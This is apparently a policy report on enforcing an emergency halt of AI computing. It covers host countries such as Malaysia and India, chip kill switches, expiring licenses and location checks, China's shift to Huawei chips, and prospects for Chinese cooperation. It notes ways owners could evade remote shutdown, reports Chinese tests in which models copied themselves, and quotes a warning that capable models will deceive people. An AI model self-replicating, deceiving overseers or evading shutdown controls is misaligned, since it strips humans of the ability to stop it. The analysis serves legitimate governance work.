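Data centers and cloud computing accounted for 35.2% of the investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or about $30 billion. A halt of a few weeks would not undo that investment, but a long one could hurt Malaysia's banks. ASEAN banks are the largest known lenders to the region's data centers, with 31% of the $48 billion in syndicated loans since 2023. If tenants stopped paying rent for a year, some borrowers might default, so pressure to restart would grow as the halt went on.

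The jobs that Anwar worries about give Malaysia a reason to cooperate. He says American restrictions could affect tens of thousands of workers in the semiconductor industry, where American companies are major investors. Data centers employ far fewer people than chip factories. A government that closed a few data centers to keep its access to American companies and customers would probably save more jobs than it lost.

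Neutrality, however, gives these countries a reason not to join a halt. Wen describes the region's readiness to do business with both Washington and Beijing as part of its appeal to investors, and Pacific Forum calls Malaysia a "compute neutral". The United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about 60 billion ringgit, but China also invested about 38 billion. If China opposed a halt, Malaysia would have to offend one of its main investors, though most of this difficulty would disappear if China joined.

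The region's dependence on American chips makes compliance more likely for now, because Huawei has few to export. But threatening to withhold chips could eventually backfire. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* warned that the Biden administration's chip limits would push countries outside America's inner circle toward open-source AI, with China as its leading supplier. A host that ran freely available Chinese models on its own machines would depend less on American companies.

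A dangerous AI system would threaten host countries too, but each has an incentive to let others bear the cost of stopping it. If Malaysia has 2% of the world's compute, closing its data centers would reduce the global danger only slightly, while Malaysia would bear the full cost of closing them. But if the dangerous system were running in the Malaysian state of Johor, the government would have a strong reason to close that site, whatever it thought of the wider halt.

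India's history suggests that it would judge a halt partly by who wrote the terms. It never signed the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it regards as discriminatory because the treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and bars all others from having them. A halt that froze AI development while the United States was ahead would invite the same objection, particularly if American companies kept their most advanced models in storage.

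### Who would follow, delay or refuse

Singapore is the most likely to follow, probably within days. It has a suitable law, its economy depends on its reputation with foreign companies, and it already investigates chip diversion. It would want to see the evidence first, and its complaints about the Justice Department suggest that the evidence might not arrive quickly.

Malaysia would most likely comply in part and delay the rest. It would let American companies close their own sites and would probably act against a short list of named operators. Before acting against any others, it might ask for clarification, consult its neighbors and negotiate compensation, which could take weeks. Confidence in this forecast is only moderate because it rests mainly on Malaysia's response to a trade rule, and a real emergency might frighten the government into moving faster.

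Indonesia and Thailand would probably also delay, perhaps while ASEAN looked for a common position. Brazil is harder to predict because its courts have acted quickly against a foreign technology company but might equally protect one from an American order.

India is the most likely of the six to refuse openly if the United States ordered the halt without consulting it. American companies could still shut down their own Indian sites, so a refusal would mainly keep the state program and other Indian-owned clusters running. India might well join if it had helped write the terms. Both forecasts warrant low confidence because the United States has never asked India for anything similar.

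A delayed halt in Malaysia would probably leave more compute running than a refusal by India to halt at all. Even if American companies switched off half of Malaysia's roughly one million H100e, the remaining half would be about 13 times what India's state program had in late 2025.

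## Whether chips can be disabled remotely and China's turn to its own chips

A coalition that could disable chips remotely wouldn't need Malaysia or the Gulf states to cut power to data centers. But American law doesn't require AI chips to have a kill switch, and Nvidia says its chips don't contain one. American proposals to track chips have still given Beijing a reason to steer Chinese companies toward Huawei's chips, which the United States can't switch off.

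### What a kill switch would need

A chip with a kill switch would need a circuit that can stop it from computing, a way to receive an order, and a way to check that the order is genuine. The check would probably use digital signatures. The chip's maker or a government would sign each order with a secret key, and the chip would ignore any order without that signature. The mechanism would have to be in the chip itself or in its firmware, the low-level code that starts it up, because an owner can easily replace ordinary software.

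Such a chip keeps working until it receives an order to shut down. An owner who expected that order could disconnect the data center from the internet and continue training.

A usage license that expires avoids this problem. The chip works only while it has a valid license, and the issuer stops it by not sending the next one, so disconnecting the chip doesn't keep it running past the expiry date. But if each license lasted 30 days and expiry dates were spread evenly, the average chip would run for another 15 days after renewals stopped. One-day licenses would stop chips sooner, but then a fault at the issuer could shut down chips that hospitals and banks depend on.

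A location check can't stop a chip and only shows roughly where it is. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its own secret key, and the server times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the chip's distance d from the server is limited by

$$d \le \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, and t is the time for the round trip. If a server in Singapore gets its reply within one millisecond, the chip is at most 150 kilometers away, so it could be in Johor. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 25 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up, and would have to extract the chip's key to fake one from nearby.

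CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to show that a server has moved from Johor to Shanghai, but not that a Chinese company was renting the server in Johor.

### What Nvidia's chips contain

Starting with the H100, each Nvidia data center chip has a unique secret key and runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. These features let customers check that a chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with it. A location check or an expiring license could use them too. Nvidia could in principle write firmware that disables a chip, but the chip's owner decides whether to install an update.

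Nvidia also has a tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence, which customers install on their servers. Nvidia described the tool as read-only when announcing it in December 2025, meaning that the company can't use it to control a chip. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The tool uses server data and signal delays to check whether chips are where they should be, and it covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is about 1% of the chips that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia has sold or will sell in 2025 and 2026. Smugglers won't run the tool, but if a chip stopped reporting, investigators would at least know where to start.

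How much more Nvidia could do is disputed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's questions. His account is believable because the method is fairly simple.

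Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate an advanced chip, with a check before the chip could connect. Depending on the details, this could work much like the expiring license described above. Of the proposals known to be in preparation in Congress, it is the closest to a kill switch.

### From the Chip Security Act to the stalled H200

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make exporters verify the location of advanced chips. Foster co-sponsored the House version.

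In mid-July 2025 the US government let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip, which it had blocked in April. On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, meaning hidden ways to access or control it. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for chip tracking, and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no evidence that the H20 contained tracking or remote shutdown technology.

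Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, also denied that the chips contain kill switches and argued that nobody should add any, because hackers and hostile states could exploit them. The same objection applies to using kill switches to enforce a halt, since a thief with the signing key could also shut down any American data centers that used the same chips.

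Chinese officials began discouraging purchases of the H20 in August, especially for government work. In September, regulators banned the country's biggest technology companies from buying Nvidia's AI chips, according to Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025). The ban included the RTX Pro 6000D, a newer chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with American rules.

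On 8 December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of a much better chip, the H200, which *China's AI Chip Deficit* calls the most powerful AI chip that the United States had ever approved for China. In May 2026 it cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 each. According to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*, an independent American laboratory had to verify every shipment, buyers had to certify that they wouldn't use the chips for military purposes, and the US government would take 25% of the revenue.

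None of those companies had received an H200 when Trump left Beijing that week. *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (China Money Network, 2026) reports that Chinese companies also need approval to import Nvidia chips that the United States allows. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under license by December.

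Congress now seems likely to pass the AI Overwatch Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act as part of the annual defense bill. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, endorsed all three on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed before lawmakers could attach the bills, and that the final text could appear within days. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips.

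The Chip Security Act would do little to help a halt in 2027. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Periodic inspections of the buyer's site would count as one, so the department wouldn't have to require electronic checks. The bill also doesn't call for a kill switch, and it would mostly not cover chips already abroad.

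A later halt could disable more chips if Congress also required expiring licenses. The world's stock of AI compute more than doubles each year, so within about a year of such a rule, chips with these licenses could make up most of the compute in countries that buy from Nvidia. As long as the AI Overwatch Act's ban lasted, the only such chips in China would be smuggled ones.

### Security fears and industrial policy

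Beijing's fear of a kill switch is understandable. American lawmakers have proposed that chips be tracked, and a Chinese official could doubt that the H20 contains a switch but still worry that its successor might. The conditions on H200 sales probably added to this fear, because they send the chips through an American laboratory, where Beijing might suspect tampering.

But Beijing has not acted as though it expects Nvidia's chips to stop working. There is no sign that it has told companies to remove the ones they have. Nvidia still shipped hundreds of thousands of chips to China in the first half of 2026. Selling smuggled chips remains legal in China, although nobody can guarantee that they weren't tampered with on the way.

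Industrial policy fits the pattern better. The September 2025 ban applied to the biggest technology companies, which are the customers Huawei most needs. The H200 purchases stalled in the same year Huawei began mass production of its Ascend 950PR. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026.

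The two motives overlap because the United States can hurt a dependent buyer without disabling any chips remotely. Anyone planning a large data center in China would have learned that from the three-month block on the H20, even if Congress had never discussed location checks. The alleged backdoors probably explain the timing of the summons, and they gave officials a convenient public reason. The wish for a supply that Washington can't interrupt explains most of what followed.

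That policy has kept a large amount of computing power out of China. Ten companies buying 75,000 H200s each would have received 750,000 chips. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so that is about 750,000 H100e, not much less than Huawei's expected output for 2026.

### Who supplies China's chips now

The most detailed market figures come from the research firm IDC, in reports that Reuters has seen. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* gives the 2025 figures, and TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives those for the first half of 2026.

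| Chipmaker | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million chips (55%) | 678,000 chips (34%) |
| Huawei | 812,000 (20%) | 572,000 (28%) |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 (7%) | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 (3%) | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 (3%) | 4% |
| Hygon | No figure | 3% |

*China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese suppliers had 41% of the market in 2025 and passed 50% in 2026. IDC's figures are consistent with this. The five Chinese companies in the table had 47% in the first half of 2026, and smaller Chinese suppliers and foreign ones such as AMD together had another 19%.

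Other analysts expect a faster shift. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that the research firm TrendForce forecasts foreign suppliers will have only 21% of China's AI server market in 2026, down from 34% in 2025. IDC's figure for foreign suppliers in 2025 was about 59%, so the two firms must be measuring different things. Bernstein Research predicted in December 2025 that Nvidia's share would fall to 8% in 2026, according to *Nvidia Share of China AI-Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (TMTPost, 2025). By IDC's count, Nvidia's share was still far above 8% in June.

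IDC doesn't specify which models make up Nvidia's 34% share, or whether they include advanced chips such as the B200 and B300, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Most of the chips are probably weak. Faisal reports that Nvidia made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China last quarter. If it was still selling about 340,000 chips a quarter, as in the first half of the year, that is roughly $7,000 per chip, compared with about $30,000 for an H100.

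### Why Huawei can't make more

Chinese chipmakers have a larger share of their home market, but China's supply is still small. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 4% as much compute as Nvidia this year. The full study from Epoch AI projects that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. At the upper end of the uncertainty range, Huawei's output would be 6% of Nvidia's.

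One limit on China's chipmaking is that American export controls keep it from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, has to use older machines and print fine patterns in several passes, which is slower and costlier. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects that twofold gap to last until at least 2030.

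Another limit is yield, the share of chips that work. Defects are scattered across the silicon, so a larger piece is more likely to contain one. In a simple model, the yield is

$$Y = e^{-DA}$$

where D is the number of defects per square centimeter and A is the area of the piece. The Ascend 910C used two pieces of about 665 square millimeters, and the new Ascend 950 uses two of about 400. With 0.2 defects per square centimeter, a figure chosen only for illustration, the yield would be about 26% for the larger piece and 45% for the smaller one. Huawei probably gave up size to get more working chips. The 950 has only about half the 8-bit speed of an H100, which Nvidia released in 2022.

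Memory is currently the tightest limit on China's production of AI chips. These chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stock to run out this year. It estimates that little of Huawei's 2026 production depends on Chinese HBM.

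| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make around one million H100e in 2028, or about 1% of Nvidia's output. China could make more than this without foreign parts, because the forecast leaves out chips with slower memory, such as the 950PR, which alone adds about 375,000 H100e this year. Huawei's published plans don't include more such chips, though a shortage could change those plans.

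More smuggling wouldn't close the gap either. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese companies could supply in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it could make roughly 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's output.

Huawei's software is a further handicap. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, with Huawei's engineers there to help, but couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips. Epoch AI thinks the software could improve as more Chinese developers use it and report problems.

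These limits matter less for running models. Measured by memory speed instead of arithmetic, Huawei's 2028 output using only Chinese HBM would equal 2.8 million H100s, almost three times the figure in H100e. If a halt banned running a particular system, China would therefore have more usable capacity to run it than the 1% forecast suggests.

The comparison with Nvidia can also mislead, because it suits a race in which both sides keep buying chips. During a halt, the coalition's chips would be idle, and the relevant measure would be how much China could add to its own stock. On this year's figures, Huawei alone adds 880,000 H100e to a national stock of perhaps 3 to 3.5 million.

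### Does seeking a switch cost the coalition leverage?

Chinese chips are fewer and slower than Nvidia's, but no American company can refuse to license them or send them a shutdown order. The United States can still limit how many chips China makes. Under the MATCH Act, companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. Refusing permission would probably reduce production over months, but chips already installed would keep running.

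Critics of export controls argue that this kind of pressure undermines itself by pushing buyers toward other suppliers. The Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon told Fortune (2025) that banning the H20 was "effectively handing the AI market and training over" to Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese companies. A kill switch could do more lasting damage than a ban. A customer might come back when a ban ends, but one that thinks Washington can turn off its data center has a permanent reason to buy elsewhere. The damage can also come long before the benefit. Beijing summoned Nvidia over a bill that had not passed, and the version now before Congress wouldn't require a switch.

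McGuire argues that Huawei can't catch Nvidia, so the United States should keep its controls. The production figures support this for the next few years, because Huawei has enough customers but is short of memory and good manufacturing capacity. Huawei's growth hasn't fully replaced the Nvidia chips China lost. Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips to China in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose by less than 270,000. Other Chinese suppliers made up some of the difference.

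This reply is weaker in the long run, because the money Nvidia loses can pay for Chinese factories. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. That would still be far less than Nvidia makes, but several times China's current stock.

Dropping the idea of a remote off switch probably would not prevent China's turn to its own chips. China was trying to replace foreign chips well before 2025, and the bans on sales gave it a stronger reason to do so than any proposal for location checks did. A switch would now give the coalition little it could use in China, though the coalition would also lose little there by adding one.

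The case for a remote off switch is better in the Gulf and Southeast Asia. Buyers there still depend on American chips, so they might accept expiring licenses if the terms were public and specified exactly when Washington could refuse a renewal. A hidden switch would be much worse, since its discovery would confirm Beijing's 2025 allegations and give every foreign customer a reason to buy elsewhere. The United States would also have to negotiate such terms before Huawei has enough chips to offer those buyers an alternative.

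## Whether China would cooperate in an emergency halt

A coalition could switch off very little of the compute inside China, so the Chinese government would have to switch off the rest. Chinese leaders often say that AI must stay under human control, and in September 2026 they agreed with the United States to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. But nobody has asked China to stop its AI systems in an emergency, so the evidence about how it would respond is indirect. Speeches and warnings commit the speaker to little. China's behavior when relations with Washington were bad is a better guide, and it is less encouraging.

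### Warnings from Chinese scientists

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) is a useful collection of Chinese statements about AI risk. But MIRI favors a worldwide halt and chose statements that suggest China would cooperate, so the memo is not a fair sample of Chinese opinion.

Three of the scientists in the memo help lead China's AI safety association. Andrew Yao, who won computing's highest prize, the Turing Award, warned in 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI could cause human extinction, and signed an open letter that year calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. In April 2026 he said on a panel with Senator Sanders that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough.

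MIRI says the third, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, also fears deadly AI, but it quotes him only as complaining that international agreements on AI are fragmented. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in *Science* that Xue and Yao both co-wrote, is better evidence. It warns of humans losing control of AI.

None of these scientists can order a data center to stop. No leading Chinese or American developer paused its work after Zeng signed the 2023 letter. In an emergency, the scientists could help mainly by saving time. If Washington sent Beijing evidence that a model was dangerous, Chinese leaders could ask experts they already know to check the evidence.

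### Speeches and emergency plans

Official statements are a better guide to policy. According to MIRI, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for early warning and emergency response systems at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) describes the same speech as a call for shared governance rules and technical standards. Both accounts can be right, but MIRI chose the part that supports its argument.

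Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, came closest to describing a halt when he told the Security Council in 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". He was calling for the ability to stop, and none of the official statements in MIRI's memo calls for an actual stop to AI development.

China's national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, also lists AI among the risks officials should prepare for, along with others such as epidemics and cyberattacks. A ministry that wanted to act quickly could cite the plan as its authority, but the plan doesn't specify what an AI system would have to do before officials shut it down.

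### A safety association and tests for extreme risks

Institutions take money and effort to build, so they are stronger evidence of concern than speeches. The China AI Safety and Development Association links existing universities and laboratories and represents them abroad. MIRI dates the association's founding to June 2025, though members had already presented it in Paris that February. The association is not a regulator and can't order anyone to stop.

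Chinese laboratories also test models for extreme risks. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two freely available models copied themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of leading models in seven areas, including biological weapons, deception and self-replication. No model crossed the "red lines" the laboratory had set for unacceptable danger.

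These tests matter for a halt because they let Beijing check an American warning for itself. If the United States described a dangerous behavior and how to test for it, a Chinese laboratory could run the test on Chinese models within days. However, the laboratory set the red lines itself, and the government has not promised to act if a model crosses one.

### Past agreements

In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. MIRI fairly presents this as an agreement about AI. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, it was in practice the first time the two leaders had formally ruled out letting AI decide on nuclear strikes.

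Neither side is known to have broken the agreement, though outsiders cannot check. Keeping it is also easy, since neither government seems to have wanted an AI to launch its missiles. The agreement is therefore good evidence that the two leaders can agree on a narrow limit that suits both, but weak evidence that China would give up something it wants.

In September 2015, Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets. Security firms saw fewer such attacks from China over the next year, but by late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement. That is a poor precedent for a permanent ban, but an emergency halt might need to last only a few weeks, and the 2015 agreement seems to have worked for longer than that.

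### Unanswered calls

China has often cut off contact in a crisis. In April 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan, the US embassy tried for hours to reach Chinese officials, who didn't answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister refused a call from the American defense secretary. Beijing also suspended climate talks in 2022 and nuclear arms control talks in 2024 because of disputes over Taiwan.

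One likely reason for unanswered calls is that Chinese officials don't want to say anything before the top leaders have decided on a position. Refusing a call is also a way to show anger. Either motive could apply after an AI incident, especially if each side suspected the other of causing it. A twelve-hour silence would not ruin a halt meant to last a month, but it could be very dangerous if an AI system were attacking Chinese networks and Beijing thought the attack was deliberate.

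All of these crises were about sovereignty or military pride, and China might respond differently to an AI that threatened both countries. Its reaction to the Fukushima nuclear accident is a more hopeful precedent. Five days after the tsunami in March 2011, the Chinese government suspended approvals for new plants and ordered safety inspections of existing ones. It didn't resume approvals until October 2012. Nobody had pressed China to do this, and it gave up some growth in an industry it wanted to expand, though it kept its existing reactors running.

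### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The two governments first held official talks on AI in May 2024. They issued no joint statement, and China used the meeting to protest against American chip controls. They then held no formal talks on AI risks for two years, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The gap is only partial evidence that China would not cooperate in a halt, since Geopolitechs describes the second Trump administration as lukewarm about restarting the talks.

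Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. Four days later, China's foreign ministry announced that the two presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as reported in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House had not formally announced a dialogue by then. The two sides signed no AI agreement, although some websites have reported one. Trump told Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails "when we are competing with each other".

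The dialogue took place on 20 September, when Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, discussed AI with Vice-Premier He Lifeng during trade talks in New York, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)).

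Xi's state visit to Washington followed on 23–25 September. It ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but each government published a list of results. The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes the AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Judging by the White House text quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the American list is nearly the same but calls AI "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred term.

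The accounts of the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, match less closely. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). Bessent said the two had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Neither point is in the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

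| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks on keeping powerful models from non-state actors | A dialogue on AI, with no details of its scope |
| Washington, September | An "SI Dialogue", next exchange by November, and a channel for SI incidents | An "AI Dialogue", next exchange in November, and a channel for AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November | Undefined "minimum guardrails", and humans involved in military decisions | The two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control |

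The September results are the best established because only they appear in nearly the same words in both governments' accounts. Bessent may well be right about the military agreement, since such accounts are selective, but China has not publicly committed to it.

Even the September results leave a lot undecided. The incident channel is supposed to cover AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). In mid-November the governments still hadn't said who would staff the channel, which incidents they would have to report, or what either side should do after an alert (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*). They hadn't announced a date for the November exchange either. There seems to be no public report that it took place, unless the governments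 count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Trade officials run the dialogue. According to an analysis from Fudan University, this was likely to push the talks toward trade issues such as export controls. These officials meet often, which helps keep the channel open. But they are used to exchanging concessions, so a request to stop an AI system could turn into a negotiation about chips.

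### Beijing and the calls for limits in November

On 9 November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising outside testing and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that China didn't sign, but neither did the United States, Google or Meta. China's absence is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse a halt. It may not have wanted to sign a text written by a small group of mostly Western signers.

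In September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, though China was willing to keep talking to the United States (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). In mid-November another spokesperson called for international cooperation on AI, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026).

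Two more calls for limits came later that month. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries on 23 November to develop a global framework within a year, and OpenAI's leaders proposed on 30 November that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their systems may become. It isn't clear how Beijing has responded to either. Its past statements suggest it would prefer Guterres's proposal, but a year-long UN process can't replace an emergency halt, which has to start within days.

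### Why Beijing might refuse

China has a lot to gain from continuing while the United States stops, because a long American halt would give it a chance to catch up. The Chinese government also wants AI used throughout the economy. In August 2025 it set a target of more than 90% adoption for AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2030.

Distrust may be an even bigger obstacle. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted the AI talks because it feared losing the race, and that it would tighten its controls anyway. The new American rule on rented chips came out a few days before the Shenzhen meeting. After the meeting, Bessent said in an interview that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official who read that interview could easily conclude that an American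 request to stop was meant to protect that lead.

Chinese experts who favor cooperation also set conditions. AI Safety in China quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University as saying that China would not accept risk assessments or compliance rules defined by the United States alone. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping agreement unrealistic and recommends working on narrow risks that both countries clearly share. These are not official positions, but a halt that Washington designed alone and announced to Beijing would not meet either expert's conditions.

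Beijing also has reason to doubt that Washington would stop. *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that Trump vowed in Shenzhen to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI. Xi, by contrast, is currently asking for safeguards, partly out of self-interest, because limits on the most advanced systems would slow the United States more than China. That self-interest makes his offer to cooperate more believable, but it gives little indication of whether he would accept limits if China were ahead.

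Still, the relationship has survived more pressure in 2026 than the earlier crises would suggest. Xi met Trump despite the new chip rule and used the meeting to ask for closer coordination on AI safety. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts expect the rule and an unfinished tariff deal to test the détente, so it may not last.

### If both governments see the danger

China would probably join a short halt if its leaders believed that a system threatened China as well as the United States. They would want evidence that Chinese scientists had checked. That evidence could be hard to get if the danger appeared first in the most advanced American models. Chinese models might be months away from showing the same behavior, so testing them might not confirm the danger. The United States would then have to let Chinese scientists examine an American model, or at least its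 records, and many American officials would see that as giving away secrets.

Beijing would also need to see that the United States had stopped. Chinese officials could tell at once if ChatGPT or Claude went offline, because millions of users would notice. It would be much harder for them to confirm that a company had stopped an internal training run or that the Pentagon had stopped using a model. Chinese leaders would probably insist on jointly written terms that applied equally to both countries.

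If Xi ordered a halt, the government could probably end most frontier training within a day or two, but shutting down every copy of a particular model in the country would take longer.

The greatest risk in this case is delay. The two governments have no agreed test for a serious incident, so they could spend the first days arguing about whether the alert was genuine. Joint exercises, which Xiao recommends, would shorten that argument. Without them, China might take a week or two to join. Confidence in this forecast is only moderate because it assumes both leaders would interpret the evidence the same way.

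### If only Washington wants to stop

China would most likely refuse a broad halt that it thought unnecessary. It might not refuse openly, since Xi has often said that AI must stay under human control. It would more likely reply that it shares the concern, wants more evidence and thinks the UN should discuss the matter. Chinese developers would keep working in the meantime.

The United States could offer China technology in exchange for its agreement. More Nvidia chips might not be enough, because Beijing has discouraged its companies from buying the ones they can already get. Advanced memory and chipmaking machines would be more tempting, but they would leave China much stronger after the halt, and Congress is moving toward tighter controls. Threatening new sanctions would confirm the suspicion that the halt was a form of containment.

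China would be more likely to agree to a narrow request. If thieves stole a dangerous American model and posted it online, for example, Washington could ask Beijing to keep Chinese companies from running it. China would give up little by agreeing, and it has its own reasons to fear a powerful hacking tool that anyone can use. The request would also fit what Bessent said in May about keeping such models from non-state actors. China's internet regulator already removes AI products that break its rules, so it could block public copies of the model fairly quickly. It would have more trouble finding private copies, and the Chinese military might want to keep one.

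### If the accident happens in China

Beijing would be easiest to persuade after an accident in China, and it would need no American evidence. If an AI system shut down a Chinese power grid or bank, the leadership would see a threat to public order and its own authority. It would probably stop that system as soon as it understood what had happened.

That understanding might come late. In early January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded doctors for sharing warnings about a new virus. By 23 January, the government had closed off the city of 11 million people. Local officials and companies might also hide an AI accident for fear of punishment, and the central government might then react forcefully. Its power to enforce a halt within China would be greatest in this case.

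China's halt might still be narrower than other countries would like. After Fukushima, China suspended approvals for new nuclear plants but left existing reactors running. After an AI accident, it might similarly ban new training runs and releases but let companies keep offering older models. China would also be reluctant to stop its whole industry if American companies carried on, so it might ask the United States to stop too, and a coalition that wanted a halt should probably agree to that.

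Beijing would have reasons both for and against using the incident channel. Reporting an accident would be embarrassing and could invite sanctions. But many of China's best models are free to download, so copies of a dangerous one would already be on computers in other countries, and Beijing would need foreign governments to stop those copies. Washington could make a report more likely by promising in advance not to punish a country that gives prompt warning.

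### If both countries stop without a treaty

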